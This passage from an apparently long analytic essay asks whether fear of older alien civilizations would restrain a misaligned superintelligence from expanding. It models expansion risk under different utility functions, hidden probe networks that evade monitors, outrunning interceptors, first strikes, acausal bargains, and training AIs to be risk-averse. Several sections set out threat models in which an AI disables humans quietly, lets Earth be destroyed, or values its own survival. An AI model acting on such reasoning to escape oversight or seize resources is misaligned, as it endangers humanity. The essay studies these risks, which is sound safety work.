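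The AI could also expand in stages. If it considered each tenfold step separately, a linear AI would accept up to a 90 per cent chance of destruction at every step. A logarithmic AI would accept up to 71 per cent to go from one star system to ten, but only about 5 per cent to go from 10<sup>19</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup>, the last step. The logarithmic AI would become more careful as it grew, but it would already be conspicuous by then.

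### How much the AI may keep

In Scott Alexander's story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, a newborn superintelligence bargains with an imagined older one. A reader pointed out that the bargain assumes diminishing returns. A linear paperclip maximizer would prefer a 50.001 per cent chance of a whole universe of paperclips to a guaranteed half. The reader added that a logarithmic maximizer would be far more willing to negotiate.

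The apparent contradiction with the logarithmic case above disappears once we consider what the AI gets in return for holding back. The table shows how high the chance of destruction must be before each AI settles for a given share.

| What the AI keeps if it holds back | Linear | Logarithmic | Satiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star system | All but certain | 98.5 per cent | 1 per cent |
| One galaxy | All but certain | 45 per cent | Almost zero |
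| Half of everything | 50 per cent | 1.5 per cent | Almost zero |

An AI whose utility is logarithmic in resources would readily accept half the universe, but it would take almost any risk to avoid being confined to one star. A more powerful civilization that wanted to restrain it would therefore do better to offer it a large territory than to forbid all growth.

Bostrom's test for resource-satiable goals has a similar limit. An AI passes if it prefers one galaxy for certain to a one per cent chance of a hundred. A linear AI would be indifferent, since both options have the same expected size. A logarithmic AI would pass, but it would still risk a strike for the chance to leave its home star. Passing the test therefore tells us little about whether an AI would be content with one star system.

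### Danger at home and survivors abroad

So far, staying small has been perfectly safe and a strike has destroyed everything. Neither is realistic. Suppose that an AI which stays small has a probability *q* of being lost anyway, perhaps to a rival AI from Earth, and that a strike on a large AI leaves some of its star systems standing. The AI then holds back only if

*r* > [*u*(large) − (1 − *q*) × *u*(small)] / [*u*(large) − *u*(survivors)].

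Both changes favour expansion. A higher *q* makes the top of the fraction larger, and more survivors make the bottom smaller.

If the satiable AI has a 10 per cent chance of being lost at home, its threshold rises from 1 per cent to about 11 per cent, so a 2.6 per cent risk abroad would no longer restrain it. This applies only to dangers that expansion would reduce. A danger that threatens the AI equally at any size lowers the value of both options by the same proportion, so it does not change the choice.

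How much of the AI would survive a strike matters even more. If home is safe and a strike would leave the satiable AI with the equivalent of half a star system, its threshold is about 50 per cent. If the strike would leave it with more than one system, the AI has no reason to hold back, because even the worst outcome of expanding is better than staying small. The same is true of any goal for which more resources are better. Watchers can deter such an AI only if it expects them to hunt down almost every piece of it, which becomes harder the more widely it spreads.

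### How bad destruction would be

Zero is only a convenient value for destruction. If the AI gives it the value *d*, and staying small is safe again, the threshold becomes

[*u*(large) − *u*(small)] / [*u*(large) − *d*].

A worse *d* makes the AI more cautious. A 2.6 per cent risk would restrain the linear AI only if destruction were about 37 times as bad as owning all 10<sup>20</sup> star systems would be good. The logarithmic AI needs roughly the same ratio.

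Some goals could make destruction this bad. An AI might strongly value its survival as an end in itself. Or it might want to minimize some quantity and fear that watchers would produce a lot of it out of spite. But a paperclip maximizer has no such reason to consider destruction this bad.

An AI that is eventually destroyed can still achieve part of its goal. Paperclips made before the strike still count, and if the nearest watchers were a thousand light-years away, the AI would have at least two thousand years to make them. In the discussion of *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, another reader imagined an AI with a botched goal that is best served if the AI is destroyed and takes a large part of the nearby galaxies with it. The reader argued that a vast number of possible goals can be served well even if the AI does not survive. The threat of destruction would deter such an AI weakly or not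 at all.

### Patience and impatience

An AI with a linear goal could be quite impatient and still hold back only if destruction were almost certain. Impatience does make expansion less valuable, because most of the reward lies in the distant future. Suppose the AI values everything 1 per cent less for each year it has to wait, and spreads at almost the speed of light through a region with about four stars in every thousand cubic light-years, as there are near the Sun. Expansion is then worth about 100,000 times as much to it as the home system alone. This is a tiny fraction of 10<sup>20</sup>, but the AI would still hold back only if destruction were 99.999 per cent certain. At 10 per cent a year, expansion is worth about a hundred home systems, and the threshold is 99 per cent.

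Impatience also weakens the threat. If the AI discounts the future at 1 per cent a year, a loss two thousand years from now matters about two billionths as much as the same loss today. An impatient AI would fear watchers hidden in the solar system, who could strike at once, but it could mostly ignore everyone else.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, finds that patience favours restraint in a different setting. In the basic model, a misaligned superintelligence wants zinc that humans own, and can trade for it or steal it. The AI does best if it steals unpunished and worst if it is punished, so it trades when it expects punishment. Humans punish theft only when tolerating it would be worse for them. Even without the threat of punishment, an AI that has rivals holds back because humans could flee to its rivals. If humans have nowhere to flee, a patient AI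 leaves them enough to keep producing so that it can take from them again later.

The condition on punishment also applies to watchers, who would strike only if they expected to lose less by striking than by tolerating the newcomer. The argument from patience mostly doesn't apply, because an uninhabited star has no owner who will produce less after the AI takes it. A patient AI has more to lose from a strike but also more to gain from expanding.

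A patient AI might search for watchers before expanding. If expansion would produce value over ten billion years, waiting a million years to search would lose about one ten-thousandth of it. Yet a linear AI gains almost nothing from the search if it could only respond to finding watchers by staying at home. Waiting is worthwhile if finding them early would let the AI save a reasonable part of the value, for instance by bargaining. With the earlier figures, where a good search finds nine hidden watchers in ten, saving one hundredth would be enough. The AI would then delay for a long time, but would probably still expand afterward.

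### Would most misaligned AIs want more?

If nearly all misaligned AIs had resource-hungry goals, the restraint reply would fail in nearly every case. The usual reason to expect this is Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek some of the same means, including survival and resources. Seeking survival would give an AI a reason to hold back, but seeking resources would give it a reason not to. Several philosophers now doubt that AIs would tend to seek either.

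In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires we know nothing about. Gallow assigns each possible world a random number for how well it satisfies her desires, drawn so that no world is favoured in advance. In any single choice between two options, her desires are then equally likely to favour either, so she is no more likely than not to seek resources or protect herself.

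The result holds for every pair of options, including pairs in which one option risks retaliation. An AI with random desires would be as likely to expand under threat as without it. Gallow's argument therefore equally weakens the claim that an AI with unknown desires would expand and the claim that the threat of retaliation would restrain it.

Gallow does find that random desires tend to favour acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve the agent's present desires, and acts that lead to more choices later. The first bias might count against provoking unknown powers, but the last could count in favour of it. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. She is more likely to play, because playing leads to more choices. Expansion has much the same structure, because it may bring a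 strike but also opens up many later decisions.

Developers are unlikely to produce an AI with random desires, however. An AI with random desires is as likely to prefer a world with ten paperclips as a world with eleven. Training tends to reward more of something, such as correct answers or profit, and resources help achieve goals of that form. Gallow accepts that an AI trained for a task may well want to perform it, and calls for empirical work on what future systems are likely to desire.

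Sharadin (2024) argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that although almost any goal is better served by extreme resources than by none, it may not be better served by extreme resources than by moderate ones. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. The comparison with moderate resources is the relevant one for restraint, since an AI that holds back would usually still have a planet or a star. If a whole star system gives it a 99.99 per cent chance of achieving its goal, expanding can add at most one chance in ten thousand, so even a one in five thousand chance of destruction should deter it. But Sharadin shows only that many possible goals are like this, and developers might still build AIs with other goals.

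*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises a related objection to the survival part of the thesis. Survival may help an agent achieve one of its goals without helping it achieve its goals as a whole. The paper concludes that we cannot predict self-preservation without assumptions about what the agent's goals are and how much weight each one has. The restraint reply also needs such assumptions, since it relies on the AI wanting to survive.

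Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also stresses that agents have many goals. Money would help with most of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even without any risk of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but has no obvious reason to conquer the galaxy. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that AIs would pursue power to an extreme degree, however much this harmed humans. Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not show this.

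Having many goals is less reassuring at cosmic scale. Suppose the satiable AI has a second goal that adds 10<sup>−18</sup> for each star system. With one star system, nobody could detect this goal. With 10<sup>20</sup>, it contributes 100 while the first goal contributes 1, so the AI's threshold rises from 1 per cent to about 99 per cent. A single weak linear goal is enough to make an otherwise satiable AI resource-hungry, unless other goals of the same scale oppose it.

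*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to Gallow that the direction of an incentive can follow from what an agent needs to persist, without any assumption about how likely each goal is. It concedes that a direction without a magnitude is "an incentive, not a prediction". The same limit applies to the restraint reply, because fear of watchers gives almost any AI some reason to hold back, but that reason can be far too small to affect what it does.

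An AI's goals may also change. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes exceptions to instrumental convergence when other agents respond to what an agent wants. For example, an agent might change its goals to become a reliable partner to contracts. If more powerful civilizations were watching for newcomers that always want more resources, an AI could have reason to give itself goals that limited resources can satisfy. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. If so, an AI with such limited goals might not keep them.

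### Training AIs to be content with less

Intelligence alone does not make a goal satiable, so developers might try to give AIs satiable goals. Bostrom suggests that giving a superintelligence a highly resource-satiable goal could be technically easier than aligning it fully with human wishes. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Thornley and MacAskill develop in detail a similar proposal to train AIs to be risk-averse in resources, so that each further unit is worth less to them, whatever their final goals. In their example, an AI chooses a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100.

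They have humans in mind, not aliens. A linear AI with a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe would rebel unless humans offered it more than half the universe. Thornley and MacAskill recommend the function

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e<sup>−*αw*</sup>,

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars and *α* sets how quickly it becomes satisfied. With *α* at 0.01, an AI that expects humans to keep their promises with a probability of only 51 per cent would give up the same 50 per cent chance of universal power for a promise of about $394. With *α* ten thousand times smaller, the price is about $3.94 million.

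An AI of either kind would be very easy to restrain in space. Its utility nears its maximum at a few thousand dollars, or a few tens of millions, and a star system is worth far more than that. Expansion would add almost nothing, so almost any chance of retaliation would outweigh the gain.

The same AI could still be dangerous on Earth, because it could seize the planet and then stay there. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that payments would not stop an AI that is more confident of winning a rebellion than of getting paid. A superintelligence might well be that confident of defeating humans, but it could hardly be that confident of defeating unknown civilizations millions of years older.

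They also consider whether an AI might take over to prevent disasters, since a risk-averse agent cares a great deal about very bad outcomes. They argue that it would usually prefer a high chance of softening a disaster to a low chance of preventing it. Watchers could be an exception, because if only a large arsenal could protect the AI, extra resources would be worth little until it had enough to win a war, and a great deal then.

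It is unclear whether training of this kind would work at very high stakes, because developers can offer an AI real gambles worth thousands of dollars but not real chances to seize a galaxy. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000. They report that in initial experiments on language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. They also argue that a sophisticated AI would have no reason to abandon their function, because the choices it produces are strange but consistent. Many other kinds of risk aversion are less stable, because an agent that faces the same gamble many times, or has many copies facing it, may decide to ignore the risk every time.

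In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead wrote a description of an agent with this attitude to resources and trained models to take on its character. These models never saw the test format during training, yet they performed about as well as models trained directly on it, and they did better than those models on two of four unfamiliar kinds of problem. This is encouraging evidence that the attitude can generalize beyond the training examples, but these were language models answering questions about gambles. A commenter on *Risk-Averse AIs* doubted that the attitude would generalize in the required way in a badly misaligned AI, which is the case in question here.

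If the training did work, developers could make an AI restrained without making it aligned. The restraint reply would then be true of that AI because its developers chose to train it that way. A capable AI from a developer who had not made that choice could still be unrestrained.

### When the loss falls on Earth

Even a satiable AI would hold back only to avoid losses of its own. More powerful civilizations that notice its expansion may trace it back to Earth and strike. If the AI has already moved its computers and factories elsewhere, the strike would kill everyone on the planet, but the AI would lose very little.

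Suppose the satiable AI could spread quickly to ten star systems, and knows that watchers would then certainly destroy the solar system and leave the other nine alone. Its goal would be 99.01 per cent complete with one system and 99.89 per cent complete with nine, so it expands, even though the gain is less than one percentage point. It counts the destruction of Earth only as the loss of one star system out of ten. An AI that cared about people would also count their deaths, and would not expand.

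Economists see this problem in companies that can go bankrupt. The owners keep the profits if a gamble succeeds, while the creditors bear part of the loss if it fails. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) studies AI agents that have to stop when their resources run out, using a bankrupt company as an example. It finds that the pressure to survive makes such agents more cautious in some circumstances and more willing to take risks in others. An AI that has left Earth is in an even better position than the company's owners, because it also survives the disaster.

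The AI would have a selfish reason to protect Earth if it still depended on machines there, or if it expected the watchers to attack it next. Watchers who wanted to deter it would therefore threaten its own machines. But they might not know whether the AI or its makers were in charge, and attacking Earth could look like the obvious way to stop the expansion at its source.

Humans also can't count on being able to threaten the AI themselves. A commenter on *ASI Game Theory* extended the post's reasoning to humans, arguing that they are the hostile newcomers from a misaligned AI's perspective because they would stop it from pursuing its aims if they could. The AI would therefore have reason to disable or eliminate them, provided it could do so without making an unusual amount of noise. The commenter thought this would be easy because human wars and radio signals already make so much noise.

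## Hiding, outrunning or attacking instead of stopping

An AI that fears a strike from a more powerful civilization could try to avoid or survive one without staying at home. It might spread in secret, spread too fast for anyone to catch it, build weapons, or seek an agreement with whoever is out there. Fear alone does not favour stopping over these options, some of which are much more dangerous for Earth.

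### Stopping

Some writers expect machines to stay at home for reasons other than fear. The astrophysicist Sergey Popov argued in May 2026 that as civilizations become more complex, they will hand more of their largest decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would find large-scale expansion unattractive. Universe Today and *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, a paper by Sergey Ivliev, report the argument. Popov thinks people dream of settling the galaxy mainly for prestige and romance, which would not motivate a rational machine.

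This may be true of an AI that manages a civilization's affairs on its behalf. But a paperclip maximizer wants more matter to make paperclips, and would want it even if it cared nothing for prestige.

The astronomer Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio make a broader claim in a 2024 Scientific American essay, *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*. They think natural selection, which favored survival of the fittest, will play no part in the evolution of machines. Our machine successors therefore need not be aggressive or expansionist, and might live quiet, contemplative lives for a billion years. This argument shows only that machines could be peaceful. Rees and Livio also say that humans will be unable to fathom such machines' motives, which makes predicting that they would stay at home as hard as predicting that they would not.

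Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, suggests that there may be no incentive to colonize whole galaxies, because extra resources eventually bring almost no benefit. Vallstrom defines diminishing returns more strictly than economists do, requiring the benefit to grow more slowly than any root of the resources, as a logarithm does. Making copies to ensure an outcome also brings diminishing returns. If one copy of an archive has an even chance of surviving, ten independent copies give a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one will survive, and an eleventh adds almost nothing. An AI that wanted only safety could therefore stop after a few star systems. But an AI with a logarithmic goal would still gain something from every tenfold increase in resources, and self-copying machines could achieve that increase with very little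 effort from the AI.

The usual objection to all these arguments is that a single splinter group could expand anyway. Ivliev points out that advanced civilizations need not share values, so even if most stay at home, one old civilization that does not could seed a large region over millions of years. This is a serious problem for using these arguments to explain the quiet sky, because every civilization would have to make the same choice. It is less of a problem for the restraint reply, which concerns a single AI. Any splinter group would then have to come from Earth, as a rival AI or a copy that no longer obeys.

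Craig Walton, an earth scientist, explains in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* how disobedient copies could arise. Evolution requires variation, inheritance and selection, and machines that copy themselves across the galaxy would have all three. They would vary because they would have to adapt to local materials and energy sources, and because the speed of light would prevent them from keeping their information identical. The copies that spread most would become the most common. Walton concludes that an AI determined to avoid evolution could not expand at all. An AI that accepted this argument would have a good reason to stop completely, because it could not be sure that a small expansion would stay small.

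Walton also finds it contrived to suppose that an AI would be aggressive enough to wipe out its makers and then never expand. But an AI whose goal could be fully met with limited resources might do that, since it would have no use for other stars.

Stopping poses the least risk to Earth from watchers, because it gives them no expansion to punish. The AI would also have nowhere else to live, giving it a selfish reason to protect the solar system.

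### Hiding

Ivliev accepts that AI would change the motive for going into space, but not that it would remove it. A rational AI might reject empires and still want backups, because a war, an asteroid or a failure of the AI itself could destroy everything in one place. Probes could also preserve knowledge and observe other living worlds. Ivliev proposes that backups are worthwhile when

*pV* > *c*,

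where *V* is the value of what a disaster at home would destroy, *p* is the probability of such a disaster in a billion years, and *c* is the cost of the backups.

Sending probes to other stars would take little energy. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1 per cent of the speed of light has about 4.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> joules of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar collector near Earth would receive in about nine hours. The probe could travel 100 light-years in ten thousand years and cross the galaxy in about ten million, roughly a thousandth of the galaxy's age. There are about ten thousand target systems within 100 light-years, so one launch a year for ten thousand years would reach them all. If each successful probe then built two or three more from local material, there would be between a million and a billion sites within a few million years.

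Ivliev expects these machines to be hard to notice. They would stay dormant for long periods, communicate rarely, avoid planets with life and copy themselves only within strict limits.

The formula omits the possibility that the probes alert watchers. If the probability of this is *s*, and the AI would lose everything on being discovered, backups are worthwhile only when (*p* − *s*)*V* > *c*. Because *c* is so small, the decision depends mainly on whether staying in one place is more dangerous than attracting attention.

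Quiet probes would probably escape distant astronomers. Surveys for waste heat from galaxy-wide industry, for example, would miss them. Watchers with their own machines in many star systems would be much harder to evade. If they monitored one system in a thousand and noticed every probe that arrived there, a hundred probes sent to different systems would have about a 90 per cent chance of all going unnoticed. For ten thousand probes, the chance would be about 1 in 22,000. A few backups might therefore stay secret, but a network on the scale Ivliev describes almost certainly would not.

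Each probe would also have to slow down on arrival, which would release about as much energy as an 11-kiloton nuclear bomb. Spread over ten years, this is only about 140 kilowatts. Nobody would be likely to see it from another star, but a monitor in the same system might.

Ivliev recommends that humans search the Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits for old probes. He也 counts the lack of any clear artefact as evidence that no wave of expansion has reached us. If humans can hope to find quiet probes, a civilization millions of years older should be able to find them in its own territory.

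Hiding could still give the AI time to grow. In the discussion of Scott Alexander's *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, one reader argued that an AI which arrives late should grow as secretively as possible, because older AIs would be growing more slowly by then and it could gradually catch up. But the AI would then be hiding to prepare for rivalry, and watchers who found its hidden network might well interpret it that way.

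None of these strategies would hide Earth. Its atmosphere already shows signs of life, and a network of probes spreading outward from the Sun could be traced back to the solar system. If watchers discovered the network, the AI might survive in copies they had missed, but Earth would be the easiest target.

### Outrunning

An AI that could spread fast enough might not need to hide. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argued in 2013 that a single civilization could send probes to every galaxy within reach. The title of their paper, *Eternity in Six Hours*, refers to how quickly a civilization using the energy output of a star could launch them. Olson likewise thinks a civilization able to take over its own galaxy would have the technology and ambition to expand to others.

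A rough calculation shows why the launch might be so quick. A 10-kilogram probe at half the speed of light has about 1.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> joules of kinetic energy. A billion of them, one for each of a billion galaxies, would have as much energy as the Sun gives off in 0.4 seconds. The probes would also need some way to brake, and many would fail. If these problems meant the project needed ten thousand times as much energy, that would still be only an hour of the Sun's output. An AI that could collect a millionth of the sunlight would need about 115 years to gather that much.

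After that, punishment might be useless. Watchers a thousand light-years away would not see the launch for a thousand years. If they immediately sent interceptors at 99 per cent of the speed of light, they would catch a probe flying directly away from them at half the speed of light about 4,000 years after its launch. A probe flying at 90 per cent of the speed of light would be caught after about 22,000 years, and one as fast as the interceptors would never be caught. To deter a resource-hungry AI, the watchers would also have to catch nearly every probe.

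Speed would not help probes escape an old power that already had machines around most stars, because some of those machines would be ahead of the probes.

The possibility of escape also gives watchers a reason to strike early. If an AI could escape within hours of finishing its launchers, the watchers would have to strike while it was building them, or even before, when they knew less about its intentions. Baum and colleagues made a similar point about humanity. An aligned AI that built the same launchers would look just as alarming.

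Trying to outrun the watchers is very dangerous for Earth, which can't flee as the probes can. Watchers who acted in time would aim at the launchers in the solar system. Those who acted too late to stop the first probes might still strike to prevent more launches.

### Attacking and arming

Fear of a stronger power can also be a reason to prepare for war. Naudé quotes an argument by Miller and Felton that even a peaceful species might settle its neighbourhood in self-defence, because evolution could easily produce an imperialistic or murderous species somewhere else. Naudé adds that humans may be wise to develop AI faster, since we may need it to detect alien AIs and protect ourselves from them. By this reasoning, anyone who fears watchers has a reason to expand, even though expanding might provoke them.

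Fear can even start a war that nobody wants. In a Hobbesian trap, named after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, each side strikes because it fears the other will. Suppose an AI and some watchers have discovered each other, and each must decide whether to strike without knowing what the other will do. In the table, the first number is the outcome's value to the AI and the second is its value to the watchers.

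| | Watchers hold fire | Watchers strike |
|---|---|---|
| AI holds fire | 10, 10 | 0, 9 |
| AI strikes | 9, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both sides prefer peace, but the AI does better by holding fire only if the probability *x* that the watchers strike is below 25 per cent. Its expected payoff is 10(1 − *x*) if it holds fire and 9(1 − *x*) + 3*x* if it strikes.

Suppose the AI thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the watchers are aggressive and will strike whatever happens, and that this alone is not enough to make it attack. Peaceful watchers might also strike, out of fear of the AI. If the AI thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that peaceful watchers would do this, the total probability of a strike rises to 28 per cent, and the AI does better to strike first. Watchers who can follow this reasoning have more to fear from the AI, and so a stronger reason to strike themselves.

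Karim Jebari and Niklas Olsson-Yaouzis applied the idea to signalling in *A Game of Stars* (2018). Two species with no common language would find it very hard to reassure each other, so a message to aliens could lead to conflict even if both sides wanted peace.

Naudé uses games based on earlier work to reach a harsher conclusion about signalling. In one, Earth can broadcast or stay silent, and a hidden civilization that receives the broadcast can reply, ignore it or strike. A strike destroys Earth and benefits the attacker, which no longer has to worry about what Earth might do later. Every other outcome is worth nothing to either side. The hidden civilization therefore does best to strike if it receives a broadcast, so Earth does best to stay silent. In a second game, aliens who know about Earth can strike or do nothing. If they do nothing, Earth gets a chance to destroy them, so they strike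 at once.

Both results depend heavily on the payoffs. In these games, peace is worth nothing, a strike always succeeds, and the attacker loses nothing by striking. In the table above, peace is worth slightly more than a successful strike, which makes it possible for both sides to hold fire. Naudé mentions that a strike could reveal the attacker's position, but the games leave this out. Dam's model shows that a chance of third parties acting can make striking first the worse choice.

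Naudé also warns that these arguments may project human habits onto machines. AIs did not evolve under the same pressures as humans, and might prefer to collaborate or to avoid each other. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) suggests that an AI that discovered an unrelated biological civilization would probably regard it as neither a threat nor a resource. If so, alien AIs may have had no reason to care about Earth so far, but could have one as soon as humans build a superintelligence.

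A young AI would be reluctant to attack a much older power, because the attack would probably fail. If striking is worth only 1 to the AI whatever the watchers do, it should attack only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that they will. The watchers have more reason to strike first, because their attack would probably succeed now but might fail once the AI had grown.

Hidden backups could make the AI less likely to attack. Suppose they raise the AI's payoff from 0 to 6 if the watchers strike while it holds fire. Holding fire is then better for the AI no matter how likely a strike is, because it no longer has to strike first to survive. Nuclear powers keep missiles on submarines for much the same reason. If the backups could hit back, the watchers would also gain less from attacking.

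Earth would benefit from a more stable peace, but it would not share the AI's protection if the peace failed. Weapons also make the first stage of this arrangement dangerous, because watchers may be unable to tell a deterrent from preparations for an attack.

### Bargaining with an imagined elder

In Alexander's story, an AI called 9-tsiak wakes up more than two billion years ago with the goal of maximizing a quantity called A. It quickly works out that it is almost certainly not the first superintelligence, and that any older one would have an overwhelming lead. It could spend thousands of years building weapons terrible enough to force concessions from an older AI, but it decides to negotiate immediately by simulating the entity it most fears.

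The simulated Older Brother says it reasoned the same way when it woke up, because no superintelligence can be sure it is the oldest. It asks 9-tsiak to imagine two superintelligences a thousand light-years apart, each with an even chance of being the weaker. If each promises in advance to spare the other, both are almost certain to survive. They might merge their goals, or the stronger might leave the weaker its own star system.

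The Older Brother then asks 9-tsiak to spare any civilizations that might one day build a superintelligence, keep signals and probes out of their star systems, and conceal its own large engineering works. 9-tsiak agrees. In 2114, an AI on Earth tells a human that it is the reason aliens never came, although it has existed for only sixty years. Writers on decision theory call such a deal acausal, because the parties never communicate and each relies on its own model of the other.

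Even in this story, where fear of an older power has its full effect, 9-tsiak gives up conquest but does not have to give up expansion. It may still build on a large scale wherever young civilizations can't see the results.

Several readers thought that killing younger rivals might work better. One proposed that an AI should destroy every younger AI and every civilization that could build one, so that it would be the oldest by default. Another replied that this would end badly if the AI ever met a more advanced one. A third suggested making peace with existing AIs while conquering civilizations that have not yet built any, much as companies collude to keep newcomers out of a market.

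This last plan is hard to answer, because an AI that never comes into existence cannot take revenge. The Older Brother appeals to Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment about a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver who can read the traveller's intentions offers a lift only if the traveller will really pay on reaching town. Travellers who would pay therefore get the lift, even though paying does not benefit them once the ride is over. The Older Brother presents sparing young civilizations as a similar policy, one that allows AIs to come into existence.

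But 9-tsiak already exists when it has to choose, so destroying a young civilization wouldn't undo its own creation. An older AI could punish it, but the reader who proposed the collusion plan pointed out that this would take a lot of resources and be dangerous. An AI that had conquered many civilizations might have enough resources to win.

Other readers doubted that the oldest AIs would bargain at all. An AI that appears early in the universe's history can guess that it is among the oldest, so it has less to fear and can demand better terms. An AI from Earth would appear almost 14 billion years after the Big Bang. If older AIs exist, it would have good reason to want a deal with them but much less to offer.

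The younger AI could at least offer the older one a way to avoid a destructive war. Suppose the older AI would win nine times in ten, but the war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources at stake. Fighting would then give the older AI 72 per cent of the total on average, and the younger one 8 per cent. Even if each AI values resources in direct proportion to the amount it gets, both would do better with any agreement that gives the older one between 72 and 92 per cent. If the war would destroy 90 per cent, the older AI would do better to accept any share above 9 per cent than to fight. One reader of the story similarly argued that a weaker AI able to ruin nearly everything might get an even split.

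A newcomer thus bargains best when it has very destructive weapons, but building them could provoke the attack it is trying to prevent. Another reader objected that no sane AI would let a rival keep expanding if it knew the rival had committed to doing as much damage as possible.

The deal also requires promises the parties can trust. 9-tsiak negotiates only with its own simulation, so it learns nothing about whether any real elder has made the same promise. If two AIs did meet, each would have to prove that its code committed it to the agreement. One reader expected an arms race between AIs that could fake such a proof and AIs that could detect fakes. Another thought the mere possibility that the fakers would win was enough to make the arrangement fail.

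Earth would be safer if real watchers kept rules like the Older Brother's and our AI followed them too. But the rules exist to protect civilizations that might still produce a superintelligence. Humans would already have produced one, so a misaligned AI could decide that its promise no longer covered them.

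## Which rules self-interest would lead a misaligned AI to keep

An AI that followed the Older Brother's rules would be respecting cosmic norms. In an appendix to the 2024 draft, Bostrom considers when superintelligences would do this. They would presumably recognize the reasons for respecting the norms. We may expect them to comply if those reasons are prudential, but if the reasons are moral, compliance may depend on whether a superintelligence has moral motives of its own.

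The passage only partly supports the restraint reply, because a misaligned AI may have no moral motives. It would then keep only the rules that serve its interests. In one of Bostrom's examples, a new immigrant may have a moral reason to obey the law even when nobody would detect a violation. An immigrant who obeyed only from fear of punishment would lack that reason.

Bostrom also describes an AI fully aligned with the cosmic host. Such an AI would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist, which a purely self-interested AI would almost never have reason to do.

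### Cheap rules and expensive ones

Self-interest gives a misaligned AI much more reason to keep some rules than to stay at home. As with staying small, the AI keeps a rule only if *r*, the chance of being destroyed for breaking it, is greater than the share of its possible success that it would give up by keeping it. A linear AI would give up nearly everything by staying in one star system, but only a millionth by leaving one system in a million alone.

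*r* depends on whether watchers would notice. The table uses the earlier 2.6 per cent chance that punishing watchers exist and assumes they always destroy an AI they catch.

| Cost of the rule | Watchers certain to notice | Watchers with a 1 per cent chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth | AI keeps it | AI keeps it |
| 1 per cent | AI keeps it | AI breaks it |
| 10 per cent | AI breaks it | AI breaks it |

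A resource-hungry AI that would take almost any risk to leave its home star might therefore still leave inhabited planets alone. Some writers recommend that AIs spare humans as a way to look trustworthy, and this rule also requires giving up little.

When an AI gives up so little by keeping a rule, however, even very unlikely possibilities matter, and some of them count against keeping it. For example, simulators might be looking for the most ruthless AI. So the AI needs some reason to think that watchers who favour the rule are more likely than watchers who would punish the AI for obeying.

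An AI that gives up a millionth of its resources to follow a rule also gives watchers little evidence that it would be a safe neighbour, if they know that almost any AI would do the same. A large sacrifice would be stronger evidence, but a resource-hungry AI would refuse to make one.

### Would the AI know the rules?

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than humans at discovering cosmic norms, but some possible norms look impossible to work out by thought alone. For example, a norm might limit how hard a newcomer may push for its own goals by giving each civilization a certain number of votes. Bostrom lists several ways to allocate them, including one vote per person, per civilization or per joule of free energy, and extra votes for older or more powerful civilizations. Physics gives no reason to prefer any of these, and a selfish AI would be tempted to believe in whichever suited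 it best.

The 2026 critical essay on the cosmic host examines the assumptions behind Bostrom's argument one by one. The most basic is that advanced civilizations are rational in some sense we would recognize. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver argues that evolution does not tend towards human-like intelligence. Octopuses, for example, have dexterous limbs but have never built a radio telescope. Aliens could be well adapted to their own world without having anything like our idea of a rule.

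The next assumption is that some civilizations can coordinate. Messages between distant stars take so long that civilizations could hardly bargain and would have to settle on policies in advance. Where two territories met, each side could check only what the other did near the border. The essay also distinguishes norms, which last because many parties expect one another to keep them, from domination, in which one strong party can impose a rule with almost no effort. A selfish AI would not care about the distinction, since it would fear a single strong enforcer at least as much as a shared code.

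Preferences about the cosmos as a whole might also change. For example, civilizations that sleep until the universe is colder might wake and disagree with everything the others had settled in the meantime.

Even stable preferences give an outsider no reason to act unless they are morally binding or somebody backs them with rewards or threats. The essay proposes five principles that cooperative agents anywhere might share:

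- keep your beliefs accurate;
- give some moral weight to every being that can be harmed;
- put the prevention of extreme suffering first;
- cooperate with similar agents elsewhere;
- avoid irreversible steps.

A paperclip maximizer has its own reasons to want accurate beliefs, and often to be cautious, but none to care about suffering.

The strongest assumption is that a superintelligence can find out what the host prefers. According to the essay, reasoning or simulation alone probably could not establish even that a host exists, and an AI may need evidence from searches for alien signals.

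Despite these doubts, at least one dangerous watcher could exist. But an AI that fears punishment without knowing the rules cannot tell which actions are safe. It could avoid attacking anyone, which most watchers would probably welcome, but it would have to guess about nearly everything else.

### Where nobody can see or punish

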